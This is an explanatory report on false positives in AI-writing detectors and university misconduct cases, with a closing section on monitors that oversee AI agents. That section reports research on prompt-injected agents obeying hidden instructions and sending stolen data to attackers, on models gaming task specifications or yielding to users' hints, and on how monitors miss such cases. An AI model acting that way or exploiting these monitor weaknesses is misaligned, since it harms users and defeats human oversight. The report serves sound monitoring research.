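A graded score could help reviewers decide when to doubt a classifier. Kokje and colleagues tested this with 77 people, who always saw the software's verdict on whether two faces matched. In half the trials they also saw a percentage for how similar the faces were, and in the other half they could request it. They requested it in only 12.6% of cases and did worse in those cases, mainly because they rejected more correct verdicts. The researchers suspect that people asked for the percentage when they already doubted the software, and that it failed to reassure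 them.

The percentage in the experiment measured similarity and wasn't a calibrated probability, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence scores are useless. But many detectors also display percentages that aren't calibrated probabilities.

Showing the evidence without the verdict looks more promising. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, this was the only form of help that raised accuracy when the model was right without lowering it when the model was wrong. Some other forms lowered accuracy enough when the model was wrong to cancel out their benefits. For an essay, the evidence might be a list of cited sources that don't exist or a comparison with the student's earlier work. Most AI-text detectors can't provide such evidence, because their output is based on statistical patterns that a reader can't check.

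Berger and colleagues examined 16 ways of explaining an AI's advice, drawn from four of their datasets. Expert dermatologists were no more accurate when the advice came with an explanation than when they received the advice alone. Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive, so they need testing on cases the classifier gets wrong.

### Planted cases

Airports project images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of real luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many of the weapons they catch. An institution could likewise add items with known answers to its reviewers' queue. For detectors, the most informative items would be human-written essays that the detector has wrongly flagged, since they show whether reviewers catch its mistakes. If reviewers uphold 15 of 50 such flags, the true rate at which they uphold false flags is probably between about 18% and 45%.

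Planted cases can also counter reviewers' tendency to miss targets that are rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback made people miss fewer rare targets afterwards. Feedback is essential because a reviewer who misses a real case normally never finds out.

Planted cases take time that reviewers could spend on real ones, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. The institution must also remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them, since a planted essay with a real student's name on it could lead to an accusation against that student.

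### Second readers

The two-person crews in the flight simulator failed together, probably because both people relied on the same aid. Berger and colleagues tested a method in which a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing any advice.

This method was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received the same advice directly. The gain was largest when the first reader was weak. The method needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by recombining judgements from earlier experiments, so they don't show how second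 readers would behave if they knew a case was in dispute.

The method has a serious weakness when used for accusations, which the average doesn't show. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had made up their own minds before receiving the advice. The method detected positive cases better in every dataset, but reduced false positives in only half of them. A university that considers a false accusation 19 times as bad as a miss might do better to drop a case whenever the first reader and the detector disagree. It would miss more AI writing, but no student would be accused because a second reader broke the tie.

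Second readers also need some skill of their own. In a dataset of hotel reviews, people judging whether a review was deceptive were right only 51% of the time, and in three comparisons the method did worse than advice with explanations. A second lecturer who can't recognise AI writing would do little better than chance.

### What EU law requires

Under European law, a human reviewer's independence is already a legal question. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Having an employee sign off each decision might not be enough for an institution to avoid the rule.

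The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was concerned that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the lender usually couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to do so.

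The same reasoning could apply to a detector if a university nearly always punishes students above a certain score. However, the ruling concerned credit and contracts, and a court would first have to decide whether a score for an essay is an automated evaluation of the student. The rate at which reviewers overturn scores would be relevant but hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean that they defer to the machine or that the machine is usually right. Planting false flags among the real cases and checking whether reviewers overturn them could show which explanation is correct.

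Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since training in the flight simulator didn't reduce errors of omission.

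Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate confirmation matters, given how poorly the two-person crews did.

Many of the tools in the earlier sections may fall outside the Article, because it covers only high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that detects prohibited behaviour by students during tests. It doesn't clearly include a detector that scans coursework, and ordinary content moderation and fact-checking aren't on it.

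Under the Act's original text, Article 14 would apply to the uses on that list from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 December 2027 at the latest for those uses, and 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. These dates may have changed, and the Act's latest consolidated text will have the current ones.

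## From a flag to a finding of misconduct in schools and universities

Several people usually consider a flagged essay before a university punishes the student. Suppose a teacher sees the 98% score in the first section's example and suspects the student. She can just talk to him, or she can report him to the university's academic integrity officer, who decides whether there is enough evidence to go further. The student can reply in writing or at a hearing, and the officer or a panel then decides the case. If the student disagrees with the decision, he can appeal within the university and may later ask a court to review it. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports one successful appeal, by a Houston student who had received an F for supposedly AI-generated work.

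The university is supposed to prove its accusation, but the student can easily end up having to disprove it. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC, found that integrity officers at Australian Catholic University had asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories. The University of Melbourne's student union, UMSU, described a hearing in which a student was asked only whether there was any reason the writing might have "come up as AI generated". Few students know enough about AI detectors to answer that. The university dropped the allegation a week later.

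A false flag can harm a student even if nobody finds her guilty. Bergin describes a nursing student who waited six months for Australian Catholic University to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" in the meantime, and she believes this was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate job.

### What "more likely than not" means for a score

Adelphi University in New York and the University of Minnesota, whose cases appear below, both ask whether it is more likely than not that the student broke the rules, a standard lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. This amounts to a cut-off of 0.5 on the probability of guilt. Under the cost rule, a university that uses this cut-off treats punishing an innocent student as no worse than letting a guilty one go. The cut-off also stays the same whatever the penalty. Adelphi sent its student to a plagiarism workshop, while Minnesota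 expelled a student from a doctoral programme, which does far more harm if the finding is wrong.

If a flag is the only evidence, the average probability that an accusation is true equals the detector's precision. For the first section's detector, precision is above 50% whenever more than 1.1% of the essays are AI-written, and it is 91% when 10% are. On average, a flag from this detector would meet the standard of proof at almost any university.

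The average may be badly wrong for the student at the hearing. Suppose the student writes in the style from the earlier example, which makes the detector flag 20% of honest essays. If 10 of 100 essays by such students are AI-written, the detector flags 9 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 honest ones. Only 33% of the flags are then correct, but a panel that relied on the 91% would find against all 27 students. The panel could check for this by running the detector on work that the student wrote under supervision. If the detector flags several of those pieces, its flag on the disputed essay is weak evidence that AI wrote it.

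Taken literally, a standard that requires only a probability above 50% could convict students without any flag. The Dutch news service RTL Nieuws analysed hundreds of master's theses from twelve universities and found AI-written text in nearly 60% of them, according to Vox's *RTL* (2026). On that figure alone, a panel could find that any one of these students had used AI, without opening the thesis. Philosophers of law call such cases proof paradoxes. One common answer is that a finding should rest on evidence that would probably have been different if the accused were innocent. A flag usually meets this requirement because the detector rarely flags an honest essay, but it is much weaker evidence against a student whose honest essays are flagged one time in five.

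Even a correct flag doesn't prove a breach of the rules, since the student may have disclosed the AI use, as UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) points out.

Some courts require more certainty. The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for education disputes, requires universities to establish AI fraud "beyond reasonable doubt", according to Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court*. There is no agreed probability for that standard, but if it means 95% certainty, a flag from the same detector would meet it on average only where AI wrote more than about 17% of essays.

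### Newby v. Adelphi University

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi, handed in an essay for a course on world civilisation. A tutor from a university programme for autistic students and others with related conditions had helped him. The professor gave the essay a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. The record of what followed is in Supreme Court, Nassau County's *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026). (In New York, the Supreme Court is a trial court.)

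The student and the professor gave different accounts of their meeting. The student says he denied using Grammarly, a writing assistant with generative features, to write the essay. The professor reported that the student admitted using Grammarly but denied that AI had written the work. The student's parents had run the essay through Grammarly's own AI detector and another called ZeroGPT, and in his written objections he reported that both detectors gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

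On 3 December the integrity officer sent a notice stating that the professor had found the student responsible. It ordered the student to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or have his registration put on hold. The notice treated the professor's report as the judgement, which surprised the professor because he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision. He told the student by email that the system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again" and encouraged him to object.

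The student appealed. Two days later the same officer denied the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the professor's evidence and found that it met the university's standards.

The court annulled the finding on 28 January 2026. In such cases a New York court reviews whether the university had a rational basis for its decision and substantially followed its own rules, without deciding afresh whether the student cheated. Justice Randy Sue Marber held that the professor's email undermined the accusation and left the finding without a valid basis. She also held that Adelphi had denied the student an adviser of his choice, had failed to consider the two rival detector results, and had made the right of appeal meaningless by letting one officer decide both the case and the appeal. Adelphi had to clear the student's record and withdraw the penalty, but the court did not grant his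 request for a tuition refund.

Marber's reading of the email is debatable, because the professor criticised the process but did not withdraw his view that AI had written the essay. The procedural failings are harder to dispute.

The court did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy or on who wrote the essay, but CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found that Newby did not use AI to cheat. The law firm LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) is more accurate and treats the case as one about fair process.

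Adelphi should have considered the rival results, but they would not necessarily have settled the case. With the first section's detector and a base rate of 20%, a flag makes it 96% likely that the essay is AI-written. If an equally good detector with independent errors passes the essay, the probability falls to 69%, and if a second one does, it falls to 19%. But if the rival detectors miss half of all AI writing, the probability is still 85% after both have passed the essay. A panel would need to know how often each detector misses AI text, whether their errors overlap and whether the student tried any other detectors.

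### Washington State University counts its false flags

Two weeks after the Newby judgment, Washington State University told instructors that it had cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector. Davis (2026), a vice provost, explained why in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*. The university had run 148,547 pieces of student work through the detector in autumn 2024. Assuming a false positive rate of 1%, the lower end of the range he attributed to Turnitin, Davis estimated that almost 1,485 pieces "were likely flagged" wrongly.

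That estimate is too high for a 1% rate, because it applies the rate to all the work and not just the human-written part. A 1% rate gives about 1,188 false flags if 80% of the pieces were human-written, and about 743 if half were. Davis's main point still holds, since even 743 false flags in one semester is a lot. But a false flag isn't an accusation, and the memo doesn't give the number of honest students whose teachers reported them.

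Davis also disclosed that between 2023 and 2025, 33% of its hearing boards' cases about inappropriate AI use ended with the student "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted a detector result with no other evidence. The boards were applying the university's existing ban on findings based on a detector alone, but the students still had to go through the process.

The boards found only that the evidence against these students was insufficient, not that they had written their own work, so the 33% isn't a false positive rate. If 90% of such flags were correct, dismissing 100 cases would clear 90 students who had used AI and 10 who had not. By the cost rule, that is worthwhile only if a wrongful finding is more than nine times as bad as a miss. A board that asked only whether AI use was more likely than not, and relied on the 90% precision alone, would have found against all 100. A ban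 on detector-only findings therefore works as a stricter standard of proof, even if the university's code doesn't describe it as one.

The flags in these cases may also have been less reliable than average. Teachers who find invented references or a suspicious editing history normally submit them as evidence, so if a teacher searched for such evidence and found none, the student is less likely to be guilty than the flag alone suggests. The lack of other evidence means very little if the teacher never looked for it.

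### Rules about detector evidence

Universities give a score very different roles in a misconduct case.

| Role of the score | What happens if nothing else supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enough by itself | The university can still find against the student | In effect, Adelphi's handling of the Newby case |
| One item among several | The case should fail | Washington State University |
| A reason to look further | The teacher asks questions, then drops the matter | Some teachers at Washington State before the cancellation |
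| Barred | The question doesn't arise | Curtin University |

An institution can show the panel the score as one piece of evidence among several, or use it only as a reason to look further, in which case the other evidence has to be sufficient without it. The second approach makes it harder for a panel to count a flag twice, once as a score and again as the teacher's suspicion.

Washington State University's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* applies the corroboration rule to every kind of evidence, so no single item is expected to prove a case on its own. *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, an article by the Australian consultancy CAQA, summarizes the message from regulators and ombudsmen as a warning not to confuse indicators with proof.

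Universities may not follow their own written rules in practice. Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* told staff that a Turnitin score could be an initial flag but never the sole evidence for a referral. But emails and documents that Bergin obtained indicate that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. One paramedic student, whose essay Turnitin had scored at 84%, asked for further evidence and received a copy of the essay without the highlighting.

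According to internal documents that Bergin saw, the university registered nearly 6,000 misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures "substantially overstated". It said it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. The law firm MinterEllison later wrote in *AI in academic investigations* that the university had used AI detection to implicate nearly 6,000 students and had dismissed a quarter of the cases because the students were wrongly identified. This misstates the numbers, because some of the cases were unrelated to AI and a dismissal doesn't prove that the student was innocent.

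Requiring additional evidence also helps only if that evidence is good. Australian Catholic University's list includes invented references, which are hard to explain innocently, but also the "absence of typographical errors", which any spelling checker can produce. In a 2024 case before a Munich court (Gesetze Bayern, 2024), a student complained that the university was treating human errors as a sign of AI. If examiners can count both mistakes and their absence against a student, they will find corroboration for almost any flag.

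Australian Catholic University dropped Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. The University of Waterloo in Canada switched it off that September, citing research on unreliability and bias against students whose first language isn't English, according to its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025). Curtin University in Western Australia also removed it, and its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) emphasises trust and clarity. Since 1 January 2026, Curtin has used no AI detection tools when assessing student work, according to its *GenAI use at Curtin*.

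The University of New England, also in Australia, says it has allowed unrestricted AI use in learning tasks since early 2026 and uses controlled settings to test what students can do. It therefore no longer needs a detector. This removes most of the problem of proving AI misuse, though supervised tests can't easily replace a thesis or a long research essay.

### Findings that courts upheld

Universities have won cases in which they had evidence other than a score. At the University of Minnesota, Haishan Yang took a doctoral exam in August 2024 that allowed course materials but prohibited AI. According to Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, the four graders became suspicious, and one compared the answers with an AI program's. Yang denied the charge in a 35-page response and chose a formal hearing, where he had an advocate and both sides could cross-examine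 witnesses.

The panel unanimously found it more likely than not that Yang had used AI. It cited irrelevant sources, missing citations, inconsistent testimony and the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. It did not rely on detector evidence, although Yang later complained that the university had submitted an AI-probability score. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026, finding substantial evidence for the decision. A federal court had already dismissed a separate lawsuit, holding that notice, an advocate, a hearing and an appeal had satisfied due process, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*.

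Like the New York court in Newby's case, these courts only reviewed the university's decision, so the Minnesota ruling doesn't independently establish that Yang used AI.

In Dubai, a master's student argued that detection software was too unreliable to justify his dismissal. The Court of Cassation rejected his appeal on 29 October 2026. Ali (2026) reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that doubts about the software did not invalidate the other evidence, which included nonexistent court rulings.

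Invented references also need investigation. In the summer of 2026, the Dutch Council of State decided three cases involving faulty references. In one, a Groningen student said ChatGPT had introduced errors when he asked it to reorganise his bibliography, and he had an earlier version without them. The university still suspected fraud because three sources cited in the text were missing from the bibliography. The judge searched for the sources online, found a suitable match for each and cleared the student. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) notes that judges rarely do such checks themselves.

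The other two students lost. One, in Rotterdam, had used AI to compile her bibliographies without making the full declaration her programme required. The other, in Maastricht, denied using AI and blamed her errors on incomplete notes, but the judge couldn't find the errors in the notes she submitted. Erasmus Magazine reports that the judge had no conclusive evidence against her but considered fraud the best explanation. That sounds like a lower standard than "beyond reasonable doubt", since the best of several explanations can still be doubtful.

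German universities also bear the burden of proof. Universität Potsdam's *KI und Prüfungen* (2026) says detection software can help discover cheating and strengthen other indications, but isn't yet evidence in its own right. If the facts fit a typical pattern of cheating, courts may accept this as prima facie proof, and the student then has to show a serious possibility of another explanation. The administrative court in Kassel classed unauthorised AI use as serious deception in two rulings of February 2026, according to Hochschule Stralsund's *Einsatz von generativen KI-Systemen* (2026).

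Schools usually impose smaller penalties, and courts have been reluctant to interfere. Hingham High School in Massachusetts gave a student a Saturday detention and zeros on two of the six parts of a history project. A judge found that the school had explained its rules adequately and that the penalties were within its discretion, according to The Decoder's *US court ruling backs school's right to penalize students for AI cheating*. In Germany, the Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg (*2 E 8786/25*, 2025) refused interim relief to a ninth-grade pupil who had received a failing mark for using AI.

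### What universities lose without a detector

Teachers will still suspect students after a university switches its detector off. Some at Washington State had used the score to decide when to compare an essay with earlier work or look for firmer evidence, according to WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. They objected that the university already prohibited the misuse Davis cited, and that it had removed the tool mid-semester without a replacement. Teachers of online and writing-heavy courses could not easily switch to supervised exams.

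Davis's own memo contains a strong argument for their side. He wrote that even human experts can have false positive rates of 4% or more, higher than Turnitin's. If 80% of the 148,547 pieces of work were human-written, readers with a 4% rate would wrongly suspect about 4,750 of them, four times as many as a detector with a 1% rate would flag. Most teachers are not experts at recognising AI text, so their error rate could be higher. But teachers may report only their strongest suspicions, which would produce fewer false accusations than this calculation suggests.

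A university can measure a detector's error rates, overall and for each group of students, but it seldom knows how often a particular teacher is wrong. In Yang's case, the panel gave weight to the graders' ability to identify AI writing, which a test on essays of known origin could have measured. A teacher's suspicion can also depend on what they expect of a student, for example when the student suddenly starts to write well.

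This argument applies only to accurate detectors, and only if teachers use them to decide where to look. It is weaker where students are allowed to polish their prose with AI, since even good detectors often flag light edits. Staff could also spend the time they give to flags talking to students about their work. The University of Minnesota's *What Faculty Should Know About GenAI Detectors* does not recommend any detector and describes a conversation about how the student did the work as the most effective way to find out what part AI played. But few teachers have time to question everyone, and without a detector they have to rely on instinct to choose whom to question.

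Some teachers may instead use free detectors, which have unknown error rates and leave no central record of the results. Davis warned that sending student work to outside tools could also violate privacy law and students' intellectual property rights. A university can prohibit this, but the ban would be hard to enforce because a teacher can leave the score out of the report and describe only the suspicion it caused.

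## Monitors that watch AI systems

A university can switch off its detector and talk to its students instead, but AI companies run too many agents for people to watch each one. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, a web browser or a code editor. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI uses a monitor built on one of its own models to review tens of millions of interactions with coding agents. The monitor flags actions that break company policy or depart from what the user wanted. Even if it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 innocent interactions, it would produce about 1,000 false flags for every ten million interactions.

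### What monitors report and what happens next

Probes are the monitors that need the least computation. They are small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and return a score. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that their probe added 0.36% to the time a model took to process a request.

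Other monitors are language models that read a transcript of what the agent did. Some return a suspicion rating, often from 1 to 10. Others return only pass or fail, using a cut-off that nobody can see or adjust.

A flag can block the agent's next action, alert an operator or send the transcript to a human reviewer. Blocking needs a higher cut-off than review because a false alarm does more harm when it stops an action than when it prompts a review. A company can also declare its system safe because the monitor has raised no flags for months.

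### Good ranking without detection

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes on a small AI agent exposed to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The agent attempted each case ten times. After the agent read the hidden instruction but before it acted, a probe scored how likely the agent was to obey.

One of the probes had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Gao then used separate safe cases to set a cut-off that should raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that cut-off, the probe caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed the hidden instruction at least once. With a 10% limit on false alarms,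 it caught four.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no unsafe cases at a cut-off that keeps false alarms low. Suppose every unsafe case scores higher than 92 of 100 safe cases and lower than the other eight. The AUROC is 0.92, but any cut-off that flags no more than five safe cases misses every unsafe case. This happens because AUROC takes every possible cut-off into account, including those with far more false alarms than anyone could review.

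Monitors with similar AUROCs can also have very different detection rates. In another of Gao's tests, monitors looked for high-stakes user messages. A text-only monitor had an AUROC of 0.940 and caught 38% of these messages with a 5% budget. Adding a probe raised the AUROC only to 0.957 but raised the detection rate to 64%. A team choosing between monitors should therefore compare their detection rates at the false positive rate it can tolerate.

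The prompt-injection result comes from one small model and one kind of attack. Before the test, Gao had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases, but the test had only 38. Catching none of them is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%, which would still be very poor.

### What counts as one alarm

A monitor's false alarm rate, like that of Axelsson's intrusion alarms, needs a unit, such as per step or per task. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of an agent's harmless steps. By the repeated-testing formula, a harmless task with ten steps has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. If they aren't, the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A team that sets its cut-off using the per-step rate but stops a task at the first flag could interrupt eight times as many harmless tasks as it expected.

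The solution is to set the cut-off using whole tasks. The team takes the highest score from each harmless task and chooses a cut-off that few of those scores exceed. In Gao's main test, each unit was a case with ten attempts, which suits a system that retries its tasks. A company whose agents try only once would need a different cut-off.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts alarms in a similar way. Its monitor watches an agent step by step and predicts whether the agent's task will fail. A successful run counts as at most one false alarm, however many of its steps pass the cut-off. With the cut-off set to allow false alarms on a nominal 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. That limit holds only on average across possible calibration samples, so a cut-off set from any one sample may produce false alarms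 on more than 10% of successful runs.

An alarm must also arrive in time. On three of the four benchmarks, two older methods caught at least 81% of failed runs, but generally just before the run ended. That is too late to save much work, and the agent may already have done serious harm, such as emailing someone's passwords to an attacker.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures when monitors first flag a conversation, using about 6,200 simulated transcripts. Some contain prompt injections, and in others a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In one example, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit if its first flag comes between the first harmful commitment and the final act, here between messages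 25 and 68.

With false positives capped at 10%, the best-timed monitor could catch 93% of the split-up attacks, but it could raise its first flag within the right period in only 50% of them. Nearly all the other first flags came too early. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparations, such as drafting the phishing email. A reviewer might want to see those, so the 50% probably understates how useful the monitor is.

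### How many safe cases a limit requires

A team that sets its cut-off at the highest score among a sample of independent safe cases needs at least 59 of them to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. The cut-off is too low if more than 5% of all safe cases would score above it. With m cases in the sample, that happens only if all m came from the lower-scoring 95%, which has a probability of at most 0.95^m. This bound first drops below 0.05 when m is 59.

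| Highest acceptable false alarm rate | Independent safe cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimum sample sizes, and meeting them does not guarantee that the monitor will detect unsafe cases. With exactly 59 cases, the cut-off has to be the highest safe score, so one odd but harmless case could push the cut-off above the scores of most unsafe cases. A larger sample lets the team set the cut-off at the second- or third-highest safe score instead.

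The cases must also be independent. Ten attempts at the same task, or ten tasks built from the same template, may all get similar scores. In a test with agents that used business software through a web browser, Gao had thousands of scored steps but only 23 independent safe templates for setting the cut-off. That was too few even for a 10% limit, so he set no cut-off. The monitor's false positive rate was zero only because, without a cut-off, it raised no alarms.

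Even a properly certified limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. In the prompt-injection test, Gao had 100 safe cases, enough for both budgets. With a budget of 10%, the two main probe-based monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20% of the test cases. If the test cases had been like the calibration cases, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%. The two sets differed in some way that affected the false-alarm rate, although the agent and the monitors were the same.

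False alarms can also be concentrated in some groups of cases, as they are with student writers, and an average doesn't show this. At the 5% setting, a text-based monitor wrongly flagged 2.7% of cases overall but 14% of those that involved the messaging program Slack.

Sometimes changing the cut-off will not help. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to spot unsafe requests about pictures, such as asking how to serve a visibly spoiled dish. On a different benchmark, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. At the lower end, the scores almost completely fail to separate unsafe requests from safe ones, so every cut-off does about as well as chance.

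High scores on the original benchmarks can be misleading too. On one set of paired questions, a probe given a plain grey image instead of the photograph still reached an AUROC of 0.96. It had learned to recognise the wording of harmful questions, so it would be little help with a harmless-sounding question about a dangerous scene.

### When harmless cases get the top score

Language models that rate suspicion from 1 to 10 can give many harmless transcripts the highest score. If 15% of harmless transcripts get a 10, at least that 15% will be flagged wherever on the scale the team sets the cut-off, because no score is higher than 10.

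Pramod and colleagues found this problem, called score saturation, in monitors that otherwise ranked cases well. One version based on Google's Gemma 4 had an AUROC of 0.91 on the split-up attacks, but its lowest possible false positive rate was 15%. A version based on Qwen3.6 had an AUROC of 0.92 and a minimum of 13%. Neither could meet a 10% limit on false positives. With a 2% limit, five of the six main Gemma tests had no usable cut-off.

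Whole-number scores also leave large gaps between operating points. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated entire conversations, a cut-off of 9 flagged 13.7% of the harmless ones. A cut-off of 10 flagged none of them but caught only 55% of the attacks. A team willing to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations would have had to choose the cut-off of 10. Averaging several ratings of the same transcript gives finer steps, but it doesn't help with a harmless transcript that gets a 10 every time.

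Changing the question the monitor is asked can help much more. One Gemma monitor, asked whether the tasks in a conversation were malicious, had an AUROC of 0.52 on prompt injections and couldn't flag anything without flagging 63% of the harmless transcripts. Every transcript in that test contained a hidden instruction, even those in which the agent ignored it, so the monitor was reacting to the instruction rather than to what the agent did. When the researchers asked it to rate the agent's latest action instead, its AUROC rose to 0.985, and it caught 99.7% of the attacks within the 10% budget.

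Most monitors that judged an agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused to take its first harmful step. Whether these flags are false positives depends on what the team is looking for. The agent did nothing wrong, but a team that watches for malicious users may want to know who made the request.

### Monitors that answer pass or fail

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as pass-or-fail monitors. The benchmark has 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless answer to the same request. The misbehaviour includes insecure code, answers that give in to a user's mistaken hints, and specification gaming, in which a model appears to complete a task while defeating its purpose.

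The monitors missed anywhere from under 10% to about 70% of misbehaviour. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. A team using such a monitor can't adjust a cut-off to trade one error for the other. It has to change the model or the prompt, and the effect can be hard to predict. Asking the monitors to quote evidence reduced misses for open safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. It did little to help them detect answers that had been swayed by a hint, perhaps because no single sentence in such an answer shows the hint's influence.

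Most of the models date from 2025 and the researchers favoured inexpensive ones, so the best current models may do better. Half of the cases in the benchmark are misbehaviour. If only one case in 1,000 were, and a monitor missed 10% of misbehaviour and flagged 10% of harmless cases, then by Bayes' rule only 0.9% of the cases it flagged would be misbehaviour.

Yang and colleagues trained a small model to monitor for insecure code. The training cut the share of insecure code it missed from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but the trained model missed 86% of specification gaming in programming tasks. A detection rate measured on one kind of misbehaviour can therefore be badly wrong for another.

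### MagicSchool's 4,002 flags

MagicSchool makes AI tools that millions of teachers use. It checks its products with language models called evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's distress, praising excessively or making a factual error. The evaluators flag possible failures but don't block anything. Analysts review the flags and decide whether the company should change a product.

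*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false flags overwhelmed analysts. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one evaluator, the share of answers that passed its factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not got worse. A second language model later reviewed 140,000 failures from six months of evaluations and disagreed with 94% of them.

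The company ran 21 evaluators on 2,482 artificial test conversations and got 4,002 flags, 24 of which marked real failures. It then had many evaluators judge an answer up to five times and flag it only if it failed every time. It also chose the best judging model for each evaluator and rewrote the instructions so that only clear failures count. The praise evaluator, for example, used to flag three complimentary phrases close together. It now requires at least five, and the praise must also displace the teaching.

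| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

At five minutes a flag, an analyst would need about 333 hours to read the first set and 7 hours to read the second. The improvement is large enough to be credible despite some doubts about the measurement. Fixed rules helped sort the first set into real and false flags, while people checked every flag in the second. The number of real failures found in the same conversations rose from 24 to 43, so the old evaluators missed some, the first audit wrongly dismissed some, or the new instructions cover failures the old ones didn't. The company also tuned the evaluators on these conversations, so precision on new ones may be lower.

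Requiring an evaluator to fail an answer on all five of five independent runs makes it miss more failures. An evaluator that catches a failure 90% of the time on a single run would catch it only 59% of the time under this rule. To check for missed failures, the team tested the new evaluators on 570 artificial examples of severe failures, 12 to 79 for each evaluator, and they caught all of them.

The test was easy by design because the team dropped borderline cases and kept an example only if several language models agreed that it was a failure. Evaluators built on similar models were likely to catch such examples. Even for failures this obvious, a perfect result for the evaluator with 12 examples is compatible with a detection rate of 73.5%. The test does not measure how well the evaluators detect moderate failures. MagicSchool could learn more by having people read a random sample of the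 answers that now pass, starting with those that failed some runs but not all.

Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge these limits but argue that the trade-off is right for a queue of possible product improvements. They would not use the same rule for a system that has to stop harmful answers before a student sees them.

### When a second check helps

Suppose each of two monitors catches 90% of unsafe cases and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If a team acts only when both flag a case and their errors are independent, the false positive rate falls to 0.25% and the detection rate to 81%. If the second monitor makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, adding it changes neither rate.

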